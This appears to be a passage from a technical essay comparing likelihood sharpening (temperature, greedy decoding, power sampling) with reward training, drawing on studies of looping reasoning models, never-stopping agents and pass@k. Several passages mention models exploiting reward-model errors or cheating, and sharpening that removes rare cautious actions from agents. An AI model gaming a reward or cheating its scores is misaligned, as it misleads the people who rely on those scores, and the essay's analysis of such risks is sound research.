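As sampling is sharpened toward the mode, quality rises and then falls, as it does when people over-optimize a reward model. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows this for an English-to-German model. Widening the beam finds more likely translations, but the BLEU score peaked at a width of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short.

Meister and colleagues looked for the same pattern in human ratings of stories and news summaries. They generated texts with seven kinds of decoding method, including greedy decoding, beam search and top-p sampling, and had five people rate each text. The best-rated texts and the human-written ones had an information content close to the model's entropy. The worst-rated texts were mostly far more probable. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly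 higher ratings than the rest.

This is good evidence that text can be too likely, but weaker evidence about text that is too unlikely, because fewer than 5 percent of the rated texts fell on that side. The ratings also cover only stories and summaries, not the mathematics problems where sharpening helped most.

### When stopping is never the likeliest choice

Suppose a person working on a task has a 2 percent chance of stopping at each step, and so stops after 50 steps on average. At T = 0.5, an imitator's chance of stopping at each step is 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.9604), or about 0.04 percent, so it stops after about 2,400 steps on average. A greedy imitator never stops, and neither does one that uses top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.95, because carrying on already has 98 percent of the probability.

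The bound on harm from a single choice does not reveal this problem. At T = 0.5, no action becomes more than about 2 percent more likely at any step, but if each step does a little damage, the total damage rises 48-fold. The earlier bound for harms that add up assumes a fixed number of steps, whereas here the imitator's choices determine how long it continues.

Other kinds of restraint disappear in the same way. Suppose that at each step a person has a 2 percent chance of resting, a 3 percent chance of checking the work, a 1 percent chance of asking for help and a 94 percent chance of carrying on. The person rests, checks or asks for help about once every 17 steps. At T = 0.5, the imitator does so about once every 630 steps, and under greedy decoding it never does. Sharpening therefore removes rare acts of caution as readily as rare acts of recklessness. For an agent that acts in the world,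 this could be dangerous even if every action is ordinary.

The result depends on counting "carry on" as a single action. If there are 98 equally likely ways to carry on, each with a probability of 1 percent, stopping is the likeliest action. Sharpening whole sequences also shortens the work, because each further step makes a sequence less likely.

| Average number of steps | No sharpening | T = 0.5, or alpha = 2 | Likeliest choice only |
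|---|---|---|---|
| Each step sharpened, one way to carry on | 50 | 2,402 | never stops |
| Each step sharpened, 98 ways to carry on | 50 | 26 | 1 |
| Whole sequence sharpened, one way to carry on | 50 | 25 | 1 |

*Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016) gives an example in which sharpening adds caution. Someone asked what day it is replies "I don't know" 30 percent of the time and names each of the seven days 10 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, a model imitating this person says "I don't know" 56 percent of the time. If the model first chose between knowing and not knowing, and only then picked a day, the figure would fall to about 15 percent. Sharpening favours the single stock phrase because the alternative is split among seven answers, and stock refusals gain in the same way. Long routine work is more like the opposite case, where sharpening reduces caution, because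 there is one obvious next step and only occasional reasons to pause.

People's chance of stopping also depends on the situation. If people stop 90 percent of the time once a job is finished, a greedy imitator will stop as soon as it detects that the job is done. It will fail to stop when stopping is less likely than continuing at every point, as may be the case in open-ended work that people give up because they are tired or bored.

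Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that common decoding methods can make a language model write forever. A model ends a text by producing a special end token. If that token's probability never falls below some fixed positive level, plain sampling is certain to end eventually. But greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and top-p sampling all discard some tokens at each step. Welleck and colleagues construct a model in which the end token always ranks last, so these methods can discard it every time.

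The model assigns the endless text a probability of zero, yet the decoding method produces it with certainty. A quantilizer that treated the whole text as one action could never produce it, because the highest probability it can give such a text is zero. Discarding unlikely tokens one at a time does not rule it out.

Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia and found that 37.9 percent of its greedy continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. They then changed the model so that the probability of ending rises with every token. This reduced the figure to zero, but it raised perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3, so the model became worse at imitating real text. For top-k and top-p sampling, a simpler remedy is to always keep the end token among the candidates.

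Text also gets worse when a model cannot end it. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) disabled the end token and made ten models write 16,000 tokens at T = 1. Another model rated the quality at about 5 out of 10 at the start and 2.5 by the end, with little difference between the methods for discarding unlikely tokens. In a separate test where models could end their texts, at least 90 percent of long texts stayed coherent and did not end in a loop. The two tests used different prompts and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

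### Reasoning models that loop

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would cure repetition. Looping did become less severe as models grew and their training data improved, according to Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* Looping then returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on AIME competition problems, sampling 20 responses per problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76 percent of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 percent. Looping fell as the temperature rose. Most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B,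 for example, looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the easiest.

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by imitating the text of a larger model, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, it looped in 30 percent of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4 percent. A perfect imitator would have looped as often as the teacher, so much of the looping must come from errors in what the student learned. In one case, the student kept restating how to sort a pair of letters. When Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher the text leading up to the loop and had it continue greedily, the teacher made progress.

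They attribute this partly to cases where the student can't tell which step is right. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and goes back to the start 30 percent of the time. The student learns that going back is an option, but can't tell which of five possible next steps is correct. Training to maximize likelihood makes it spread the 70 percent evenly, at 14 percent each. Greedy decoding from the student's probabilities therefore always goes back, whereas with the teacher's it always moves forward. Even at T = 0.5, the student goes back 48 percent of the time.

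Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with a small model trained to navigate a network with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. Under greedy decoding, the model kept returning to the start and reached the goal 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing a branch. When the training data also included some exploration of wrong branches, the model succeeded 72 percent of the time at T = 1, though its routes were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

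Loops can also arise from small errors that persist. In another version of the task, the correct policy chose evenly among the branches on each visit. The trained model's probabilities were only slightly uneven, but its most likely branch stayed the same from one visit to the next 80 percent of the time. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same branches and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent at the higher temperatures tested. Training on routes that more often took untried branches raised the greedy success rate to 100 percent.

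Both mechanisms are failures of imitation that sharpening makes worse. The demonstrator does not loop, and the student's probabilities may look reasonable at each step, but always choosing the most likely output leads to behaviour the demonstrator would almost never show.

Other studies confirm that looping is common in small reasoning models. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at problems from AIME 2025 and counted those in which the model kept resuming from a line of reasoning it had already rejected:

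| Model size (parameters) | Greedy decoding | Top-p sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Stronger models still loop, but less often. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped on 62 percent of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped on about 5 percent when they used their reasoning modes, and neither looped on any AIME 2025 problem. Some loops of digits persisted at T = 1, so sharpening is not the only cause. Duan and colleagues also found that models often repeat the same ideas in different words before they begin to repeat themselves exactly.

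### Temperature as a remedy

Most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the published instructions for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The usual default temperature of 1.0 does not sharpen the base distribution. DeepSeek's recommended range of 0.5 to 0.7 does, but far less than greedy decoding.

Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because it helps a model leave a loop but doesn't correct the errors that caused the loop. At higher temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer responses than their teacher.

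Fixing the loops directly can create other problems. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a test with 40 prompts in which 68 percent of outputs looped at a constant temperature of 0.3. A controller that used temperatures of 0.3 and 0.9 reduced the share to 6 percent, but the other 94 percent were still more repetitive than nearly all human text. A penalty on repeated tokens removed the loops and the repetition but made 73 percent of the outputs incoherent.

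Raising the temperature too far also fails. Roush and colleagues had agents built on the model Qwen3.5-9B try to fix 100 reported software bugs. At T = 2, agents using top-p sampling fixed none, because their commands turned into garbled text. A temperature that high flattens the distribution so much that top-p sampling has to keep tens of thousands of tokens to reach its cutoff. Agents fixed 51 bugs with top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose raw scores are within one standard deviation of the highest.

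Top-nσ is often nearly greedy, keeping a median of one or two tokens per step in the writing tests. In a longer version of the coding test at T = 1, agents using it fixed 52 percent of the bugs, against 46 percent for plain sampling, though the difference was not significant. Staying close to the most likely token is therefore not always harmful. A coding agent keeps getting new information from the programs it runs, which may help break up loops, and a little randomness at uncertain points may be enough to prevent the remaining ones.

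### Confidence as a reward

Decoding sharpens a model's output without changing the model. Training can sharpen it further by rewarding the model for confidence in its own output. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues both reported that this improved reasoning without any correct answers to learn from. Later studies that trained models for longer found that the models improved at first and then collapsed.

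This may happen because sharpening compounds over rounds of training. Suppose each round squares the current model's probabilities and rescales them. Two rounds are then equivalent to sharpening the original model with alpha = 4, and three rounds to alpha = 8. In the earlier example with one tempting wrong answer, the chance of a correct answer rises after the first round, drops below its starting level after the second, and falls to 5 percent after the third. The model becomes more confident throughout, so the reward doesn't reveal the loss of accuracy.

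Training toward the power distribution avoids this compounding because the likelihoods come from a frozen copy of the original model, so the target stays fixed. If the reward comes from the model being trained, and nothing holds that model near its starting point, it can keep sharpening until it puts all its probability on one output.

A model rewarded for its average confidence over a whole response can also learn to write text that makes its later tokens easier to predict, whereas greedy decoding picks each token without regard to later ones. Repetition is very effective at this, since Duan and colleagues found that uncertainty about the next token drops toward zero once a loop begins. A long loop can therefore earn more reward than a correct solution, which has to include some steps that are hard to predict.

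## Does the distinction hold for models already trained on rewards?

The distinction holds only in part. Developers have trained most deployed chat models on rewards, so an answer may be likely because it scored well rather than because people often give it. Lowering the temperature of such a model also favours high-scoring outputs, and so partly selects by outcome. Some researchers argue that reward training mostly sharpens the base model. That describes many of the measured gains, but reward training can also make rare correct answers common, even when the base model's most likely answer was wrong.

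### Temperature as a multiplier on the reward

Ideal reward training with a KL penalty of strength beta gives each output x a probability proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/beta), where r(x) is the reward. Sharpening whole outputs with exponent alpha then makes the probabilities proportional to

p(x)^alpha × exp(alpha × r(x)/beta).

The first factor is the sharpened imitator. The second is the reward with its weight multiplied by alpha, so any difference in reward counts twice as much when alpha = 2.

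The weight on the original likelihood also doubles, so the balance between reward and likelihood stays the same. As alpha grows, sampling concentrates on the output with the highest value of r(x) + beta × log p(x). Carey's argument about fixed actions applies to this mixture of utility and log-probability. The chosen output can be one that people almost never produce, if its reward is high enough.

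Suppose a trader can only hold or borrow. Real traders borrow 5 percent of the time, and the reward is 0 for holding and 4 for borrowing. The table gives the probability of borrowing:

| Model | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, no reward training | 5% | 0.3% | 0.0008% | 0% |
| Reward training, beta = 2 | 28% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Reward training, beta = 1 | 74% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

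With the stronger penalty, training makes borrowing more common, but holding remains the mode, so sharpening still reduces borrowing. With the weaker penalty, borrowing becomes the mode, so sharpening increases it. This happens when the reward advantage of borrowing exceeds beta times the logarithm of the original ratio of holding's probability to borrowing's. That ratio is 19 here, and its logarithm is 2.94, so borrowing is the mode when beta is below about 1.36.

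Raising the temperature can't undo the training. In the bottom row, it brings the borrowing rate down toward 50 percent but never to the 5 percent seen among real traders.

The same switch occurs in the earlier office example, where the extreme exploit occurred 1.1 percent of the time after reward training at beta = 20 and 57 percent at beta = 10. Halving the temperature lowers the rate to 0.03 percent at beta = 20 and raises it to 77 percent at beta = 10. The switch may also explain why one model that had learned to cheat from demonstrations and rewards cheated more under greedy decoding than at T = 1.

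The bound for sharpening still holds, but only relative to the trained model. In the bottom row, greedy decoding multiplies the trained model's probability of borrowing by only 1.35 relative to T = 1. Training had already multiplied that probability by almost 15, so with greedy decoding the trader borrows 20 times as often as people do.

### Sharpening one token at a time

The formula is exact when temperature acts on whole outputs, but only approximate for ordinary temperature, which acts on one token at a time. In an ideally trained model, a token's probability is proportional to its base probability times the average of exp(r/beta) over everything the base model might write after it. As with an imitator, low temperature sharpens the token's overall probability, not the probability of each continuation separately.

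The difference can change which action is more likely. Suppose the trader in the bottom row can borrow from ten lenders, all equally likely, and there is only one way to hold. If the first token decides between holding and borrowing, the trader borrows 89 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Sharpening whole outputs with alpha = 2 reduces that to 45 percent, because before sharpening each of the ten ways to borrow has a probability of about 7 percent, against 26 percent for holding.

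Real training also departs from the ideal because it stops before the optimum and developers often leave out the KL penalty, according to Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. The formula is therefore a guide to the direction of the effect, but it can't give exact probabilities for a deployed model.

### Trading likelihood for reward

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use the same formula to relate reward to likelihood under the original model. Taking logarithms of the trained model's probabilities π gives

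log π(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/beta − log Z,

where Z is the normalizing constant. Over a large sample of texts from the trained model, the average of log π settles near a fixed number, minus the model's entropy. The average of log p plus the average of r/beta must then also be nearly constant. If one large sample has a higher average reward than another, it must have a lower average likelihood under the original model.

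On its own, this theorem leaves little room for a trade-off. The law of large numbers also applies to each average separately, so large samples drawn in the same way all have nearly the same averages. Changing those averages requires a different way of sampling, and Tan and colleagues propose using temperature and truncation rules such as top-p.

The paper's first version, *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024), reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on people's preferences for helpful replies. Tan and colleagues drew two replies to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of truncation rule and temperature (0.5 to 1.5). When they resampled the replies many times and compared the averages, reward and log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.93. Among individual replies the correlation was 0.38, so replies that were more likely under the original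 model tended to score higher. This reversal between individual replies and group averages is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A second test used a model trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The correlation was −0.97. This is weaker support, because the reward came from comparing the trained and original models' probabilities, so part of the correlation follows from how the reward was defined.

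In the Llama test, higher temperatures went with higher reward and lower likelihood. This isn't evidence against the idea that low temperature puts more weight on the reward, because the test doesn't measure what happens when a user turns the temperature down. It included a resampling step meant to correct each set of replies back to the trained model's own distribution, as if the temperature had been 1. A perfect correction would have given all 25 settings the same averages. The differences probably remained because the procedure could only reuse the 2,000 replies already drawn for each setting.

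For whole-output sharpening, the formula gives a direct answer. As alpha rises, the average reward changes at the rate

covariance of r and log p + (variance of r)/beta.

Both terms are calculated over outputs to one prompt at the current alpha. Sharpening raises average reward unless high-reward outputs were unlikely enough under the original model to outweigh the second term. For the trader, the sum of the two terms is negative at beta = 2 and positive at beta = 1, which matches the table.

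The first version also argued that sampling settings act only on the original model's part of the formula. This holds for truncation if one rescales over whole texts, because truncation removes some texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Temperature also raises the reward factor to the power alpha, so the argument fails in that case. The published version instead aims for the whole-text counterpart of each sampling rule and reports that ordinary token-by-token rules come close enough to control the trade-off in practice.

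### What it would mean for reward training only to sharpen

Reward training can look like sharpening because both make a model's good answers more frequent. The two differ in which answers gain. Suppose that a model proves a theorem correctly in one common way and one rare way, and otherwise gives a particular wrong proof:

| | Wrong proof | Common correct proof | Rare correct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
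| Base distribution | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Sharpened, alpha = 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Ideal reward training, beta near zero | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| The same, then sharpened | 0% | 90% | 10% |

With a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for a wrong one, ideal training multiplies the probability of every correct proof by the same factor. As beta approaches zero, the model approaches the base distribution restricted to correct proofs. This limit is a quantilizer in Taylor's sense, with q equal to the base model's success rate, here 0.4. Sharpening instead raises the probability of a wrong proof on this theorem, because the base model's most likely proof is wrong.

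The claim that reward training only sharpens is therefore about training as developers do it in practice. Some surprising evidence supports it. Talwar and colleagues cite work by Shao and colleagues in which models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were only weakly, or negatively, related to correctness. A model can hardly learn new answers from rewards that carry so little information about which answers are right, so the improvement must have come largely from what the model could already do.

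### Success over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the claim by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however large k is.

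Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on rewards for correct answers. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems when each model had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily declined.

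Training can raise a model's average success on one attempt and lower its average pass@256 if it helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 percent of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90 percent on the first and lowers it to 0.1 percent on the second. Average success on one attempt rises from 2 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 99 to 61 percent.

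With enough attempts, a model may reach a correct final answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models solved. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had valid reasoning, so luck does not explain most of its successes there.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These were among the base model's most likely solutions, as expected from sharpening. This check covered only two competition problems, too few to show how general the pattern is.

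Reward training is also known to make outputs less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still trailed the base model at large k, so the lost variety accounts for only part of the gap. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did beat its base model at every k Yue and colleagues tested, presumably because the solutions contained methods that the base model rarely or never used.

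These results come from training runs on open models from early 2025. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the outcome, and suggested that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change it.

### The bias toward likely proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found a mechanism that could produce this pattern. They studied GRPO, the standard method of reward training that Karan and Du compared with power sampling. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same problem, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. They applied it to a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language where a computer can check every step, so a wrong proof cannot earn a reward by looking convincing.

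The model trained on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On held-out theorems, GRPO clearly raised success for up to 16 attempts, but at the largest numbers of attempts, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the base model. When He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability before training, they found that training usually made the likeliest proofs more likely, but almost never the rarest ones. This effect would move the common correct proof in the table above toward 100 percent and the rare one toward zero.

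GRPO's objective does not require this bias. He and colleagues note that raising a rare proof's probability by a given factor improves the objective as much as raising a common proof's by the same factor, and shifts less probability. They suspect that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, causes the bias. Sampling also makes rare proofs harder to reinforce, because training can't directly reward a proof that never appears, and a proof with a probability of 0.001 has only a 3 percent chance of appearing among 32 attempts.

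To counter the bias, they gave a smaller reward to correct proofs that the model was more likely to generate. The most likely proof in a group received 0.75 if it was correct, and the least likely received almost 1 if it was correct, while wrong proofs still received nothing. Over one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the new reward solved 8,065.

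In a larger run, the new reward raised the share of held-out theorems proved within 128 attempts from 83.1 to 88.8 percent. DeepSeek's own reward-trained version of the same model reached 87.5 percent, so GRPO does not always fall behind the base model with that many attempts. However, DeepSeek has not released its training data, which may overlap with the test.

Penalizing wrong answers may also preserve rare correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that training only on penalties for wrong answers improved pass@k at every k, while rewarding only correct answers reduced variety. A penalty lowers the probability of a wrong answer without shifting that probability to one particular correct answer.

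### Evidence that rewards do more than sharpen

Mittal and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same training algorithm with two different rewards. One was the log-likelihood under the original model, which produces pure sharpening, and the other was correctness. The scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH500 were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 58.3% |
| Power sampling (alpha = 4) | 65.8% |
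| Beam search | 69.2% |
| Trained on likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5% |
| Trained on likelihood, end of training | 19.6% |
| Trained on correctness, end of training | 66.9% |

On these problems, sharpening without training did about as well as training on correctness. Training on likelihood collapsed because shorter responses are more likely. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the response length during training, the final score was 60.0 percent.

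The results changed with the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on harder competition problems. Power sampling and beam search did worse than plain sampling, while training on correctness did best and improved pass@k. This is good evidence that correctness rewards add something that likelihood lacks. It doesn't show what they add to a pure imitator, since the starting model had already gone through instruction training.

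Mittal and colleagues also trained models toward p^alpha × exp(r/beta), which combines sharpening and reward as lowering the temperature of a reward-trained model does. Accuracy and stability improved with more weight on the reward. Mild sharpening (alpha = 1.25) sometimes helped slightly on the harder problems.

Other studies test whether reward training can lead models to combine skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, such as (8 − 2) × 4 = 24. Models trained on rewards solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and used arrangements of operations that were not in their training. They learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones. The base model might have occasionally produced the new arrangements too, so these results are stronger evidence of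 generalization than of wholly new ability.

The effect of reward training seems to depend on the skills a model starts with. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reward training can teach a model to combine component skills it already has, but only amplifies existing behaviour if the model lacks those skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems composed from other problems raised pass@k for models from 4 to 30 billion parameters. However, its tests used at most 32 attempts, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' study sometimes needed hundreds to overtake the reward-trained models.

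A higher pass@k is not conclusive evidence of utility-based selection, since the mild sharpening that Talwar and colleagues tested could raise it without a correctness reward. A clearer sign is a correct answer becoming common when a wrong answer was originally more likely, because sharpening whole answers would make the wrong answer even more likely relative to the correct one.

### When the two kinds of selection coincide

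Reward training and sharpening are identical when the reward is an increasing linear function of log p. They have similar effects when the outputs that score well are mostly ones that were already likely, as on mathematics problems that a model usually gets right. In those cases, lowering the trained model's temperature favours much the same answers as lowering the original model's temperature.

Likelihood sharpening and utility-based selection favour different outputs when an unlikely output has a large enough reward advantage to overtake the original mode. That output may be a brilliant proof or a way of cheating the score, and the formula does not distinguish between them. He and colleagues could safely give extra reward to unlikely proofs because Lean checks every step. If the reward model has exploitable errors, the same bonus could favour rare exploits, and a low temperature would then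 make successful exploits more frequent.
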